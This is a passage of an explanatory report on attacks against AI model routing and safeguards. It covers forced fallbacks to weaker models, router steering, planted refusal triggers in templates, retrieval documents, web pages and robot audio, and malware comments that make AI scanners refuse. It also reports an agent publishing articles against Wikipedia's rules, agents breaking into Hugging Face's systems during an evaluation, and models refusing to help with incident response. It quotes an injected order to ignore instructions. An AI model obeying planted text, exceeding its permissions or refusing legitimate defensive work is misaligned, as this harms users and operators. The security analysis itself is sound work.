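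Developers who want fallback can let Anthropic choose a model for each category, or name up to three models for the API to try in order. An entry in the response records which model declined, which one took over and the category that caused the switch. If the guard interrupts an answer that the app is displaying as the model writes it, the weaker model continues from the text already displayed. If the app waits for complete answers, the API leaves out the unfinished text and the weaker model starts again.

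Once a conversation has fallen back, the API sends its later requests straight to the fallback model for about an hour. This avoids asking the stronger model again when the guard would probably flag the conversation every time. The API recognises the conversation by a stored hash, a kind of fingerprint computed from its earlier text, and doesn't keep the messages themselves. The record applies only within one organisation. Answers sent this way lack the entry that marks a switch, because no model declined that turn, so a developer has to check the model name in the response to see that the fallback model replied.

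### How OpenAI treats suspicious requests and accounts

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company automatically rerouted high-risk traffic from its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2 in early 2026. After repeated flags, OpenAI could reroute every request from an account, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*. This continued until the restriction expired or the user obtained verified access. OpenAI has described other restrictions for its newer models.

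In June 2026, OpenAI's extra safety checks, which can slow or withhold an answer, applied to two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra. If an account had recently sent many risky-looking requests, OpenAI could run the checks on everything the account sent to those models, including requests unrelated to biology or cybersecurity. Users could retry on Luna, a faster and less capable version without these checks. OpenAI's later description of the checks covers ChatGPT, Codex (its coding agent) and the API, but no longer mentions particular models, account-wide checks or the option to retry on Luna.

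OpenAI now applies its API cybersecurity checks to models that it rates High or Critical for cyber risk, including GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. When OpenAI withdraws access because of suspicious traffic, requests return an error instead of going to a weaker model. Organisations whose data OpenAI doesn't retain can also get this error for a single suspicious request.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has a different kind of safe mode, which keeps the user on the same model but makes it less helpful. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the model refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts that seem high-risk. OpenAI trained this adjustable boundary into the model, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). A separate monitor can pause or end an agent's work if the agent seems to have misread its instructions.

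Account-level measures can hit the wrong people. In November 2026, *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* summarised a report by the news site 404 Media about Codex users who had received warnings or lost their accounts for "cyber abuse". One had been studying the software in Samsung televisions. An OpenAI engineer called the blocks "mostly accidental" and said a fix was coming.

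### What Anthropic hid when it launched Fable 5

The launch of Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 started a dispute about silent switching, although the safeguard that Anthropic hid didn't switch models. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry would go to Opus 4.8, and that it would tell users whenever this happened. It treated suspected distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model) the same way. The company said these safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

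The hidden safeguard applied to requests for help with developing the most advanced language models. According to the original system card, Anthropic's safety report on Fable 5, as quoted by the blogger Willison (2026), the model would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or making small changes to its parameters. The user would see no sign of this. Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

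After researchers complained, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) the next day that these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the new behaviour on 11 June. Anthropic later changed how it handles distillation too, so the guard now blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning instead of letting them fall back.

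In the statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe visible ones, so those have to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release the model sooner, with few false positives. Hiding the safeguard makes it harder to use as a refusal oracle, since an attacker has to judge the quality of each answer instead of reading a label. But an honest researcher has the same difficulty, and may act on a bad answer without knowing that Anthropic weakened it. Anthropic has since called its choice "the wrong tradeoff".

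Some later accounts confused the visible safeguards with the hidden ones. Hyrax's *Claude Fable 5's Silent Fallback* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells code-review software, states that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, swapped models without telling users, which conflicts with Anthropic's launch announcement. Part of the confusion may come from how Claude Code recorded switches. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, they appeared in a separate log entry, not in the text of the answer. A person watching the app could therefore have seen a switch that a program collecting only the answers missed.

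### How fallback disturbed benchmarks

Organisations that test AI models had to decide whether answers from Opus 4.8 should count towards Fable 5's score. Artificial Analysis counted these answers, which were given on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, and Fable 5 came first. The resulting score is a fair measure of what a user of the app would get, but not of what Fable 5 can do by itself.

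Vals AI, another testing company, published scores for Fable 5 both with fallback answers and with each refusal counted as a failure. The overall score hardly changed, falling from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th.

The two GPQA scores differ by about 38 percentage points, which is the share of all questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Fable 5 answered 55.56% correctly by itself, so it refused at most about 44%, and Opus 4.8 must have answered at least 84% of the refused questions correctly. Someone who set off the biology guard on this kind of question would have done little damage where fallback was on, but a lot where the developer hadn't configured it.

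The loss was larger on long tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, which tests whether AI agents can complete extended pieces of work, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 finished alone and 17.6% on tasks that Claude Code handed to Opus 4.8 partway through. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of switching, because the guards flagged mostly science tasks, which may have been harder or easier than the rest. The published figures also don't quite match. The evaluators reported that 35% of tasks switched, which would make the combined pass rate about 21.0%, but they gave 22.0%, which would imply that about 15% switched. The 35% may include tasks that the combined score treats differently.

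### Downgrades caused by text the user didn't write

Because Anthropic's guards check everything the model reads, a third party can cause a switch to a weaker model without access to the user's account. Text the user never typed can trigger the downgrade even if the user has asked for nothing. On the day Fable 5 launched, Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that a guard had flagged a bare greeting in six sessions in a row. According to Hyrax, he traced the problem to the material Claude Code sent with every request, including the names of connected tools, some of which referred to disease data.

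That was an accident, and Anthropic retrained its biology guard two months later, so the case doesn't show how often a deliberate attempt would succeed today. But an attacker could cause the same switch by planting text that triggers the guard. Suppose students use a study app that runs on Fable 5.2 with fallback turned on, and someone adds a paragraph about dangerous virus research to their shared lecture notes. When a student attaches the notes, the guard flags the paragraph and Opus 5 answers her question instead. Her later questions may also go to Opus 5, since the paragraph remains in the conversation.

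The attacker can also partly choose the outcome, because it depends on the category the text appears to fall into. In Anthropic's apps, text that resembles offensive cybersecurity switches a Fable conversation to Opus 4.8, an older model than the one that takes over for biology. Text that resembles an attempt to extract reasoning causes a block instead.

How far the damage spreads depends on where the attacker puts the text. A planted web page affects only the conversations in which the model reads it, and a new conversation starts on the stronger model again. Text in stored memory or in a tool's description can affect every conversation that includes it. When several agents share the work, a fallback may affect only one of them. Hyrax quotes Anthropic guidance that when a sub-agent hits a refusal, it moves to Opus while the rest of the session continues on Fable 5. The stronger agents might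 then rely on a summary that the weaker one wrote.

Account-wide restrictions could extend the damage. In June 2026, OpenAI described extra checks that counted recent requests that looked risky, but it didn't distinguish between text a user had typed and text in a file. If text in files did count, an attacker who got enough risky-looking text into a victim's documents could have slowed that person's unrelated work too. This is an inference from OpenAI's description, and neither OpenAI nor anyone else has reported it.

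### Whether the weaker model is easier to mislead

An attacker could put a trigger and a prompt injection in the same web page. The trigger would switch the conversation to a weaker model, which might then follow an injected instruction that the stronger model would have ignored. This helps the attacker only if the fallback model is less resistant to injection, and the evidence on that differs between companies.

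OpenAI's newer model, Astra, is clearly harder to manipulate than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, so Sol failed to refuse almost five times as often. OpenAI also describes Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection. However, OpenAI doesn't describe Sol as an automatic fallback for Astra, so these figures indicate how much protection a switch to Sol could remove, but they aren't evidence that an attacker can force one now.

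The difference was smaller for the models in Anthropic's launch system. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. In tests of attacks on coding and computer-using agents, it scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model, but it achieved the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection. Anthropic considers its resistance broadly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, so a forced switch between those two would probably have gained an attacker little. The comparison doesn't cover newer pairs, such as Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.

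An older model isn't always easier to manipulate. Opus 4.8 was much more resistant than Opus 5 in Jordan's door-in-the-face experiment, though that result may not carry over to secrets or agents.

When the technology company Cisco attacked 15 models, single-message attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks spread over a conversation succeeded between 7.89% and 88.30% of the time. Single-message attacks had similar success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 (2.19%) and GPT-5.4 (2.74%), but the longer attacks succeeded 11.16% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 24.68% against GPT-5.4. A developer choosing a fallback model therefore needs to test it in conversations, and with the files and tools it will take over from the original model.

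### Steering routers built to save money

Many services also choose between models for reasons unrelated to safety. A router is a program that sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5 launched with such a router, and that many users had thought GPT-5 was a single model. To change the model behind such a service, an attacker has to make a request look easier or harder, but doesn't need to set off a guard.

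A common kind of router estimates the chance that the strong model would give a better answer than the weak one. It then applies a simple rule:

use the strong model if w(q) ≥ α

Here w(q) is the estimated chance for the request q, and α is a threshold that the operator sets. The router computes w(q) from the wording of the request, so added text can raise or lower the estimate without changing what the user wants to know.

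*Rerouting LLM Routers* (2025) shows that an attacker can find text that, when added to any request, sends it to the strong model, and that the text also works on routers the attacker hasn't seen. The immediate harm is to the operator, who pays for the more expensive answers. Suppose the strong model costs ten times as much as the weak one. If the router normally sends half of all requests to the strong model, sending all of them there multiplies the cost by about 1.8. If it normally sends only a tenth, the cost rises more than fivefold, so the attack raises costs most for the operators who save the most from routing.

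*RerouteGuard* (2026) adds that steering requests to a weaker model can produce worse answers and leave a less secure model handling them. The researchers tested attacks on four routers from RouteLLM, a public collection, using general-knowledge questions, school mathematics problems and a small set of open-ended conversations. They set each router's threshold so that half of the requests would normally go to the strong model. One attack needs access to a router's internal calculations, which limits where an attacker can run it directly, but text optimised on one router can also work on others.

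The security vendor Adversa AI claimed in August 2025 that adding a few words to a dangerous request could push GPT-5's router towards weaker models and so get the request past GPT-5's safety training. OpenAI hasn't published how the router works. A harmful answer after a change of wording wouldn't prove that the router had switched models, because the new wording might have changed how the original model responded. To tell which had happened, a tester would need to know which model answered each time.

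The general worry is still reasonable because small differences between versions of a model can matter a great deal. In Cisco's tests of Grok 4.1 Fast, the success rate of conversation-long attacks was almost 45 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on. If a router chose between the two modes, an attacker could remove much of that protection by adding text that made a request look easy, without triggering any guard.

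### Which switches help an attacker

Someone who wants dangerous knowledge usually gains nothing by triggering a safeguard, because the request moves from the stronger model to one with less of that knowledge. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests because its safeguards route those tasks to Opus 4.8. An attacker who can choose between the models could have picked Opus 4.8 directly. Switching is risky only if the weaker model has enough knowledge to be dangerous and looser safeguards. OpenAI's option to retry requests on Luna, without the extra checks, was reasonable only if Luna's answers would do little harm.

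Fallback leaves secrets in the conversation more exposed because it sends the same request, including the system prompt and any attached files, to a weaker model. If the study app's system prompt still contains the quiz answers, Opus 5 receives them just as Fable 5.2 did. A student normally can't change the model the publisher chose, but she can move the conversation to Opus 5 by asking a biology question that the guard will flag. Triggering the guard helps her if Opus 5 is easier to talk into revealing the answers. An agent that can send email or change files has the same weakness, because the new model may also be able to do those things.

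Hidden reasoning needs separate protection when a conversation changes models. Reports in August 2026 described people recovering it through a less guarded model. Anthropic's API now removes the stored reasoning of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 before the Opus models that take over from them can read it. But when a guard interrupts an answer that is already appearing, the API passes the visible text to the weaker model, which can build on it. That text might include a useful start on something the weaker model couldn't have begun alone.

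Other switches only hurt the user. An attacker who can't see the answers learns nothing by downgrading a stranger's conversation unless they also inject an instruction that the weaker model obeys. Without one, the victim gets a worse answer, though the GPQA results suggest that it may not be much worse for short questions. Making Astra stricter for a suspicious account also doesn't move the conversation to a model that is easier to mislead, but it can deny a legitimate security researcher much useful help.

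People who lose a model's help may look for one with fewer safeguards. During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models to help it respond to the break-in, but they refused, so it used an open Chinese model instead (Fortune, 2026).

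## Triggering refusals to stop a system working

A denial-of-service attack keeps honest users from getting a service, traditionally by flooding a server with more traffic than it can handle. An attacker can do the same to an AI system by causing false positives, so that it refuses people it should help. One planted trigger can cause a refusal every time the system reads it.

Falling back to a weaker model limits the damage in some cases, because the user still gets an answer. But on Anthropic's API, only a guard's block triggers a fallback, so it doesn't help if planted text leads the original model itself to refuse.

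### Adding text to every request

Many apps put each request into a template, which is fixed text in a settings file on the user's device. Zhang, Xiong and Mao studied attackers who add a short string to the template, for example by exploiting a bug in the app or tricking the user into downloading an altered template. The app then sends the string with every request.

Their program started with a harmful request that the safeguard already refused, then repeatedly cut and replaced parts of the text. It kept changes that made the text shorter and harder to recognise but still caused refusals. The table below shows the share of harmless requests that each system refused, across general questions, programming, maths, logic and reading tasks. The strings in the table averaged 11 to 56 characters.

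| System | What the attacker could see | String at the end | String at the start | String at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Everything | 96.3% | 68.0% | 53.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | Everything | 97.2% | 92.3% | 79.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Everything | 98.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | Everything | 99.9% | 99.8% | 94.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Replies only | 85.1% | 86.6% | 51.3% |
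| GPT-3.5 | Replies only | 52.7% | 28.7% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | Replies only | 15.5% | 12.7% | 12.0% |

Each new version of Llama Guard was easier to attack than the last. Short requests were also easier to block than long ones, presumably because the string made up more of the guard's input. A list of banned words would not have helped much, because strings at the end of a request still made Llama Guard 3 block 97.6% of requests when the researchers excluded openly toxic words.

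GPT-4o was much more resistant. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning protects it, but this is doubtful because GPT-4o doesn't write out its reasoning before answering. Strings made for Llama Guard 3 worked 65.8% of the time on Llama Guard 2 but only 0.7% of the time on GPT-4o. The attack is therefore most dangerous for operators who use an open guard model, especially since Yang and colleagues showed how an outsider can find out which one a system uses.

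An attacker who supplies training data can also make a model refuse harmless requests, without touching the user's device. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on 10 examples of such refusals made it refuse 57.4% of harmless requests. After fine-tuning on 20 examples that taught it to refuse only when a request contained a particular ordinary-looking sentence, it refused 77.8% of requests containing that sentence. GPT-4o refused 2.3% and 12.5% of requests in the same two tests.

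Zhang and colleagues also tried two defences that others had designed against jailbreaks. One randomly alters the request before the guard reads it, to try to break the string, and the other adds text meant to counteract an attack. The attack still succeeded at least 40% of the time. On normal traffic, the defended guard caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and flagged more than 10% of harmless ones, which made it nearly useless. Zhang and colleagues recommend inspecting the template when a user suddenly gets many refusals, which has far fewer drawbacks.

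### Documents that block one question

An attacker who targets a retrieval system needs only a way to add a document to the collection that the system searches, not access to anyone's device. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) showed that a single "blocker" document can stop such a system from answering a chosen question. A business owner might use one to keep bad reviews out of AI summaries, or an employee might use one to hide customers' complaints. A refusal attracts less suspicion than a false answer, because AI systems often decline to answer and a refusal contains no claim to check.

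Each blocker had two parts. The first repeated the question, so that the search software would treat the document as a close match. The software retrieved the document for that question more than 97% of the time, and never for a different one. The second part made the model decline to answer. The researchers found this text by changing one small piece at a time and keeping the changes that moved the system's reply closer to a refusal.

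The tests used six small open models, which usually received the blocker document alongside four genuine ones. Depending on the model and the set-up, a blocker stopped the system from answering 28% to 73% of the questions it had answered before.

The second part was gibberish tuned to one system, so it rarely worked on another. Blockers made for one small model stopped answers to at most 19% of questions on other small models, and at most 13% on larger models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The gibberish was also easy to detect. Its average perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was 291, compared with 16 for genuine documents.

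Rewording the user's question before the search cut the attack's success rate to between 2% and 16%. When there was no attack, rewording stopped the system from answering 5% to 14% of questions that it could answer before, but let it answer a similar share that it couldn't.

Shafran and colleagues also noticed that Llama 2 7B was the easiest of three small models to block, although one safety benchmark rated it the most trustworthy. They suggest that models trained to avoid harmful output are more likely to refuse. Three models are too few to establish this, and the benchmark tested a different version of one of them.

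### Making a harmless question look forbidden

*When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models are much better at ignoring gibberish and planted instructions. Each of the paper's blocker documents instead presents the subject of a question as restricted because of physical harm, social bias or legal rules, so that the model treats an innocent question as one it shouldn't answer. If the question asks who someone is, for example, the document might describe a court order that protects the person's identity.

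The attacker never has to query the target. One language model drafts a document, and the attacker tests it on a second model until it causes a refusal. This took an average of nine model calls per question, compared with about 3,900 for Shafran and colleagues' method.

The table shows how often each kind of document stopped the system from answering factual questions that it could normally answer. The last column shows the results with a filter that rejects new documents if they look like prompt injections.

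| What the document contains | Llama 3 8B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised gibberish | 63.7% | 21.5% | 5.0% |
| An instruction to turn to a harmful topic | 74.8% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| A false safety warning with an instruction to refuse | 40.8% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| An invented restriction, with no instruction | 61.6% | 76.3% | 73.1% |

The invented restrictions blocked between 46% and 95% of questions across nine models and three question sets. These figures include replies in which the model said it was unable to answer, some of which may not have been safety refusals.

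The main obstacle was getting the system to retrieve the document. For the questions in the table, the software retrieved it 82% of the time, and GPT-5.2 failed to answer 76% of the time. The document therefore blocked the answer in roughly nine out of ten cases where it reached the model.

Li and colleagues tested six defences on GPT-5.2, and none brought the attack's success rate below 43.8% on any set of questions. Rewording the question lowered the rate to 43.8% on one set but made almost no difference on the other two. Asking for a second check on whether the refusal was justified barely helped, because the planted document contained a plausible reason for refusing. Some filters slightly raised the success rate on some questions, probably because they removed genuine documents and left the planted one. Checking perplexity didn't help either, since the planted documents read like normal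 text.

A plausibility filter let through 96.3% of the planted documents. When the researchers left out invented details such as dates and named files, it let through only 14.8%. The filter apparently rated detailed documents as more plausible, and attackers can invent as much detail as they need.

### Why the attack carries over between models

An attacker doesn't need to know which model a system uses, because documents tested on one model can also block questions on another. Documents tested only on Llama 3 8B blocked 83.3% of questions on GPT-5.2, compared with 77.6% on Llama itself. Across all 72 pairings of a test model with a different target model, success rates ranged from 42% to 85%.

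Li and colleagues attribute this to "alignment homogeneity", meaning that companies train their models to refuse for similar reasons. If a document causes one model to treat a question as a breach of privacy law, it is likely to have the same effect on other models. Using models from several companies would then protect an operator less than they might expect.

Another possible reason is that the documents are written in ordinary language. Any competent model can understand a court order, whereas Shafran and colleagues' gibberish exploited the quirks of a particular model. Even a model with little safety training might decline to answer because it believes the document. The high transfer rates fit both explanations. Comparing versions of the same model with and without safety training would help to tell them apart.

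### Anthropic's test string for refusals

In 2025, Anthropic's documentation included a fixed string that made Claude return a refusal. Developers could use it to test their code for handling refusals without sending a request that broke Anthropic's rules. They need this code because a guard can cut off an answer partway through without any message to the user.

The string worked in material that Claude read as well as in users' messages, so anyone could plant it to trigger a refusal. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists support tickets, wiki pages, log files and shared chats among the places where an attacker could put it. A refusal would also reveal that the system ran on Claude.

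Some people used the string to keep AI out. The blogger Aphyr, who was getting a lot of AI-generated spam, added it to every page of a personal website. When Aphyr asked Claude what was on one of those pages, the app paused the chat and displayed a notice that Sonnet 4.5's safety filters had flagged it. The method was unreliable, because Claude often read an older stored copy of a page and the string worked only in certain formatting. It also affected people who asked Claude about the site but had nothing to do with the spam.

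In March 2026, a Wikipedia editor used the string against an AI agent called Tom. Tom ran on Claude and had been writing articles, although Wikipedia prohibits using AI to write new ones from scratch, as The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* explains. The agent later published several complaints about its ban, which 404 Media covered in *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. According to one complaint, *The Interrogation* (2026), an editor posted the string twice on the talk page, where editors discuss an account's work.

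*The Refusal String Attack*, another post on the agent's blog, describes the result. A scheduled program kept fetching the talk page, and each time the session stopped without an error message. The logs showed policy violations, so the operator, Bryan, first removed the agent's Wikipedia task. This didn't help, and it took 12 hours to find the cause. Bryan then changed the software to replace the string before Claude could read it, and cleared the stored conversation, which still contained material from earlier runs. These technical details come only from the agent's blog, although The Wikipedian also reports that an editor used the string.

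By spring 2026, Anthropic had removed the string from its documentation. *Streaming refusals* still explained how to recover from a refusal but no longer gave developers a way to trigger one. Frichette reports that the string had stopped working by May.

Attackers can still try to trigger a guard with text about a subject it screens for. Olejnik points out in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that this is less predictable than using a fixed string, because the result depends on the provider's policy and the surrounding text.

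### Removing planted text from a conversation

One copy of the test string could disable a whole conversation. Apps usually resend the history with each message, so as long as the string stayed there, every new question led to another refusal, however harmless. Any planted text that a guard reliably flags can have the same effect. Anthropic advises developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or to clear the whole history.

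Clearing the history is simple, but the user loses the work in it. To remove only the planted text, the developer has to find it, but the refusal gives only a category and a short explanation. The planted text is most likely in whatever the app has added since the last successful answer, such as a web page, a file or the output of a tool.

If the app has added n items and one of them contains the trigger, the developer can find it by resending the conversation with half of the items removed. If the refusal persists, the trigger is in the remaining half; otherwise, it is in the removed half. Repeating this finds the item in about log₂ n attempts, or six for 64 files. The method works only if the guard reacts consistently and a single item is enough to set it off. The developer also has to send flagged text several times, which might count against the account on services that restrict suspicious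 users.

The model will read the planted text again if it is still at its source. An agent that reads the same web page every day needs a filter between the page and the model, as Tom's operator found. Copies may also remain in a summary, stored memory or the collection that a retrieval system searches.

Developers can sometimes use fallback to get an answer without removing the planted text. But if the guard has flagged an attempt to extract the model's reasoning, Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt instead of relying on fallback.

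When a job covers many documents, Olejnik recommends isolating them so that one refusal can't stop the rest, and recording any refused document as not fully assessed. Without that record, a refusal can look like a finished check. Anthropic's batch service, for example, returns a refused request as a "succeeded" result. This confusion is especially dangerous in a security scan, where it can hide malware.

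### Spoken warnings that stop a robot

For a robot, the equivalent of a refusal is to stop moving. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (April 2026), Steinberg and Gal tested whether an attacker could make a robot stop with sound alone. They simulated a household robot controlled by a language model. At each step, the model received the task, a picture of the scene, the conversation so far and a transcript of the microphone's audio, then chose one of 25 actions.

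The researchers added phrases of one to five tokens, such as an order to stop or a report of an overheating motor, to the transcript. The robot stopped less than 0.5% of the time without such a phrase, but undefended models stopped it in 9.6% to 40.4% of trials when the transcript included one.

Direct orders worked best. A warning about a spill on the floor stopped the robot in only 2.4% of trials across all models and defences, probably because the picture showed no spill. The warning about the motor, which couldn't be checked against the picture, stopped it in 10.9%.

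Two different phrases were more effective than one phrase repeated. With the most effective phrases, GPT-5 Nano stopped in 65% of trials after one phrase, 69% after the same phrase twice and 97% after two different phrases. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency. That would be sensible with real alarms, but here both warnings come from the same attacker.

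They compared seven system prompts. The undefended prompt treated the audio as trustworthy, and the other six told the model in different ways to be more careful. The table shows results for the five most effective phrases under the undefended prompt and the two prompts that reduced stops most on average. In each cell, the first figure is the share of trials in which the robot stopped. The second is the share with any disruption, which also includes calling a person to a false alarm or acknowledging the warning instead of continuing the task.

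| Model | No defence | Distrust all audio | Wait for at least three warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71% / 77% | 5% / 5% | 0% / 39% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70% / 70% | 2% / 27% | 0.4% / 5% |
| InternVL3.5 38B | 45% / 45% | 30% / 34% | 30% / 32% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 84% / 96% | 10% / 98% | 6% / 87% |

When Qwen3-VL was told to distrust audio, it rarely stopped, but in 88% of trials it acknowledged the warning or called for help. In a typical reply, it acknowledged the warning and said it would ignore it, which used up a step that should have advanced the task. An attacker could keep the robot in this loop by playing more warnings.

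The 98% disruption rate overstates the attack's effect, though. Steinberg and Gal report that the attack raised the rate by 31.5 percentage points compared with the same defensive prompt and no attack. The prompt alone would therefore have disrupted the robot's step in about two-thirds of trials, more than the attack added.

Telling the model to distrust audio cut disruption to 5% on Gemini, but with this prompt all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. A real warning and a fake one can use the same words, so a model that has only the transcript can't tell them apart. Telling the model to obey only registered voices reduced stops only from 68% to 58% on average, because a transcript doesn't contain a voice to check.

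The researchers also tested a version of Qwen3-VL with much of its safety training removed. It stopped in 14.5% of trials, and the normal version in 13.8%, so the cause in this model seems to be a general tendency to follow instructions and heed warnings. This result comes from only one model and a different kind of attack, but it gives some reason to doubt that similar safety training fully explains why Li and colleagues' documents worked on so many models.

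The models stopped less often when the operator's commands came as text, even without new instructions about audio. With only background speech coming through the microphone, they stopped in 2% to 4% of trials across all phrases and prompts, compared with 5% to 14% when the commands also came as audio. The study used no physical robots and didn't test defences outside the model, such as checking who is speaking before the words reach it.

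### Who plants the text, how long it works and how to recover

| Attack | Who can plant the text | How long the effect lasts | How to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| String in a template | Someone who can change the user's app or supply a template | Every request, until someone cleans the template | Restore the original template |
| Poisoned training data | Someone who can supply data for fine-tuning | Until the operator replaces the model | Return to an earlier version of the model |
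| Blocker document | Anyone who can add to the document collection | Whenever the system retrieves it, usually for one question | Find the document and delete it |
| Test string (no longer works) | Anyone whose text Claude read | Until the app removed it from the history | Remove the text or clear the history, and filter the source |
| Spoken warning | Someone who can play a sound near the robot or alter the transcript | One step, or longer if it affects later decisions | Check for a real hazard, then resume the task |

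A spoken warning can keep influencing a robot's decisions after it ends. Steinberg and Gal found that in four-turn conversations, undefended Qwen3-VL stopped in 87% of the turns that contained a warning phrase, compared with 28% when they tested decisions separately. They suggest that the model's earlier reasoning about safety made it more likely to stop again. Restarting the task without the old conversation might therefore work better than telling the robot to continue, although they didn't test this.

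A string in a template is easy to notice because almost everything the user asks fails. A blocker document can stay hidden much longer. If one question in 10,000 concerns the blocked subject and the system refuses 76% of those questions, the overall refusal rate rises by less than 0.01 percentage points. The few people affected see a plausible reason for the refusal and may not complain. An operator would have a better chance of finding the document by recording which passages the model read before each refusal and checking any that appear unusually often.

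## Triggering refusals to hide malware from AI scanners

Malware authors also plant text to cause refusals, aiming to stop security scanners from warning about their code. Many development teams now have a language model read new software before they install it, because models are good at working out what deliberately scrambled code does. If the model refuses to discuss a file, the scanner may never report the malicious part.

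### How a comment can protect malicious code

Programmers use comments to explain code. A computer skips them when it runs the program, so a comment can contain anything without changing what the program does. But a language model that inspects the file reads the comments along with the code.

Suppose the publisher of the study app scans every software package that its developers download. The scanner prompts a model to act as a malware analyst, then gives it the contents of a file. The file opens with a comment asking for help building a weapon, and the malicious code comes after it. A guard flags the comment, the service returns a refusal, and the scanner has no finding to record. If the scanner treats files with no findings as safe, it approves this one.

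The comment is a planted trigger. The attacker wants a refusal and has no interest in an answer about weapons. The attack works only if the guard treats the text being scanned as a real request and the scanner then treats the refusal as a clean result. The scanner's developer usually can't change the guard, which belongs to the model's provider, but can always change how the scanner handles refusals.

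The decoy can also work at the end of a file. Cohen (2026) points out in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* that a guard reading the whole file would flag the same text there. Putting it at the top helps against scanners that read in order, because they stop before they reach any real code.

An older method is to deceive the model with a false instruction. According to Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution*, this produces a "clean" verdict, while a decoy produces no verdict. The false instruction works only if the model accepts it as true or follows it, but a decoy can work even when the model has correctly recognised the malware, as long as a guard flags the decoy text.

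### The Hades packages

Early attempts used false instructions. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware prototype from June 2025 with an embedded order to ignore all previous instructions. The order failed against some models.

Decoys appeared a year later in a campaign that used Shai-Hulud, a worm that steals developers' credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of their software. According to Zscaler, a group called TeamPCP released the worm's complete source code on 12 May 2026, so other people may have carried out later attacks.

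On 8 June, researchers detected a new wave, called Hades, on PyPI, a public collection of Python software. The Hacker News (2026) reported 37 malicious files across 19 packages. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* reported 23 more files, bringing the total to 60 files in 37 packages. Several of the packages were genuine research tools for analysing genetic and patient data. Once run, the malware searched the developer's machine for access tokens, cloud credentials and other secrets.

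The main malicious file began with a long comment, followed by the scrambled code. Socket describes the comment as a mixture of fake system instructions and content meant to trigger refusals. SC Media reported that it asked for help producing biological and nuclear weapons. StepSecurity, another security company, instead describes the text as an order to ignore the scrambled code and report the package as clean. Both companies list the same versions of several packages, so the comment may have combined the two methods. Zscaler also lists two variants of the file, whose comments may have differed.

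Combining the methods would give the attacker two chances, since a guard may still flag the weapons request if the model ignores the false instruction. But if the guard blocks the reply, the model can't deliver the false "clean" verdict, so including the weapons request would hurt the attacker against any scanner that investigates refusals.

### GuardBreaker

The security company ESET found a much simpler decoy in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used early in an attack on a Ukrainian target. A comment in the script asked for help making a nuclear weapon. According to ESET's *GuardBreaker*, named after the technique, the script was meant to download and install MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses to deliver further malware.

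*Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) adds that UAC-0099 typically targets the transport and energy sectors. It has previously given Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence, access to its victims. Ukraine's computer emergency response team documented the infection chain in July 2026, and ESET's finding about the comment followed in August.

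### Evidence of intent and evidence of effect

The attackers fairly clearly added the comments to make AI scanners refuse to analyze the malware, since the comments do nothing when the programs run and would hardly make a human analyst stop reading. ESET also notes that in other recent attacks UAC-0099 checked whether common analysis tools were running on a victim's computer, so the group was already trying to avoid inspection.

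None of this shows that the comments worked. ESET describes only what the attackers were trying to do, and BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reporting doesn't name any model or product that GuardBreaker got past. The attackers may not know whether the comments work either, but adding one takes almost no effort, so it would be worth including even if it rarely helped.

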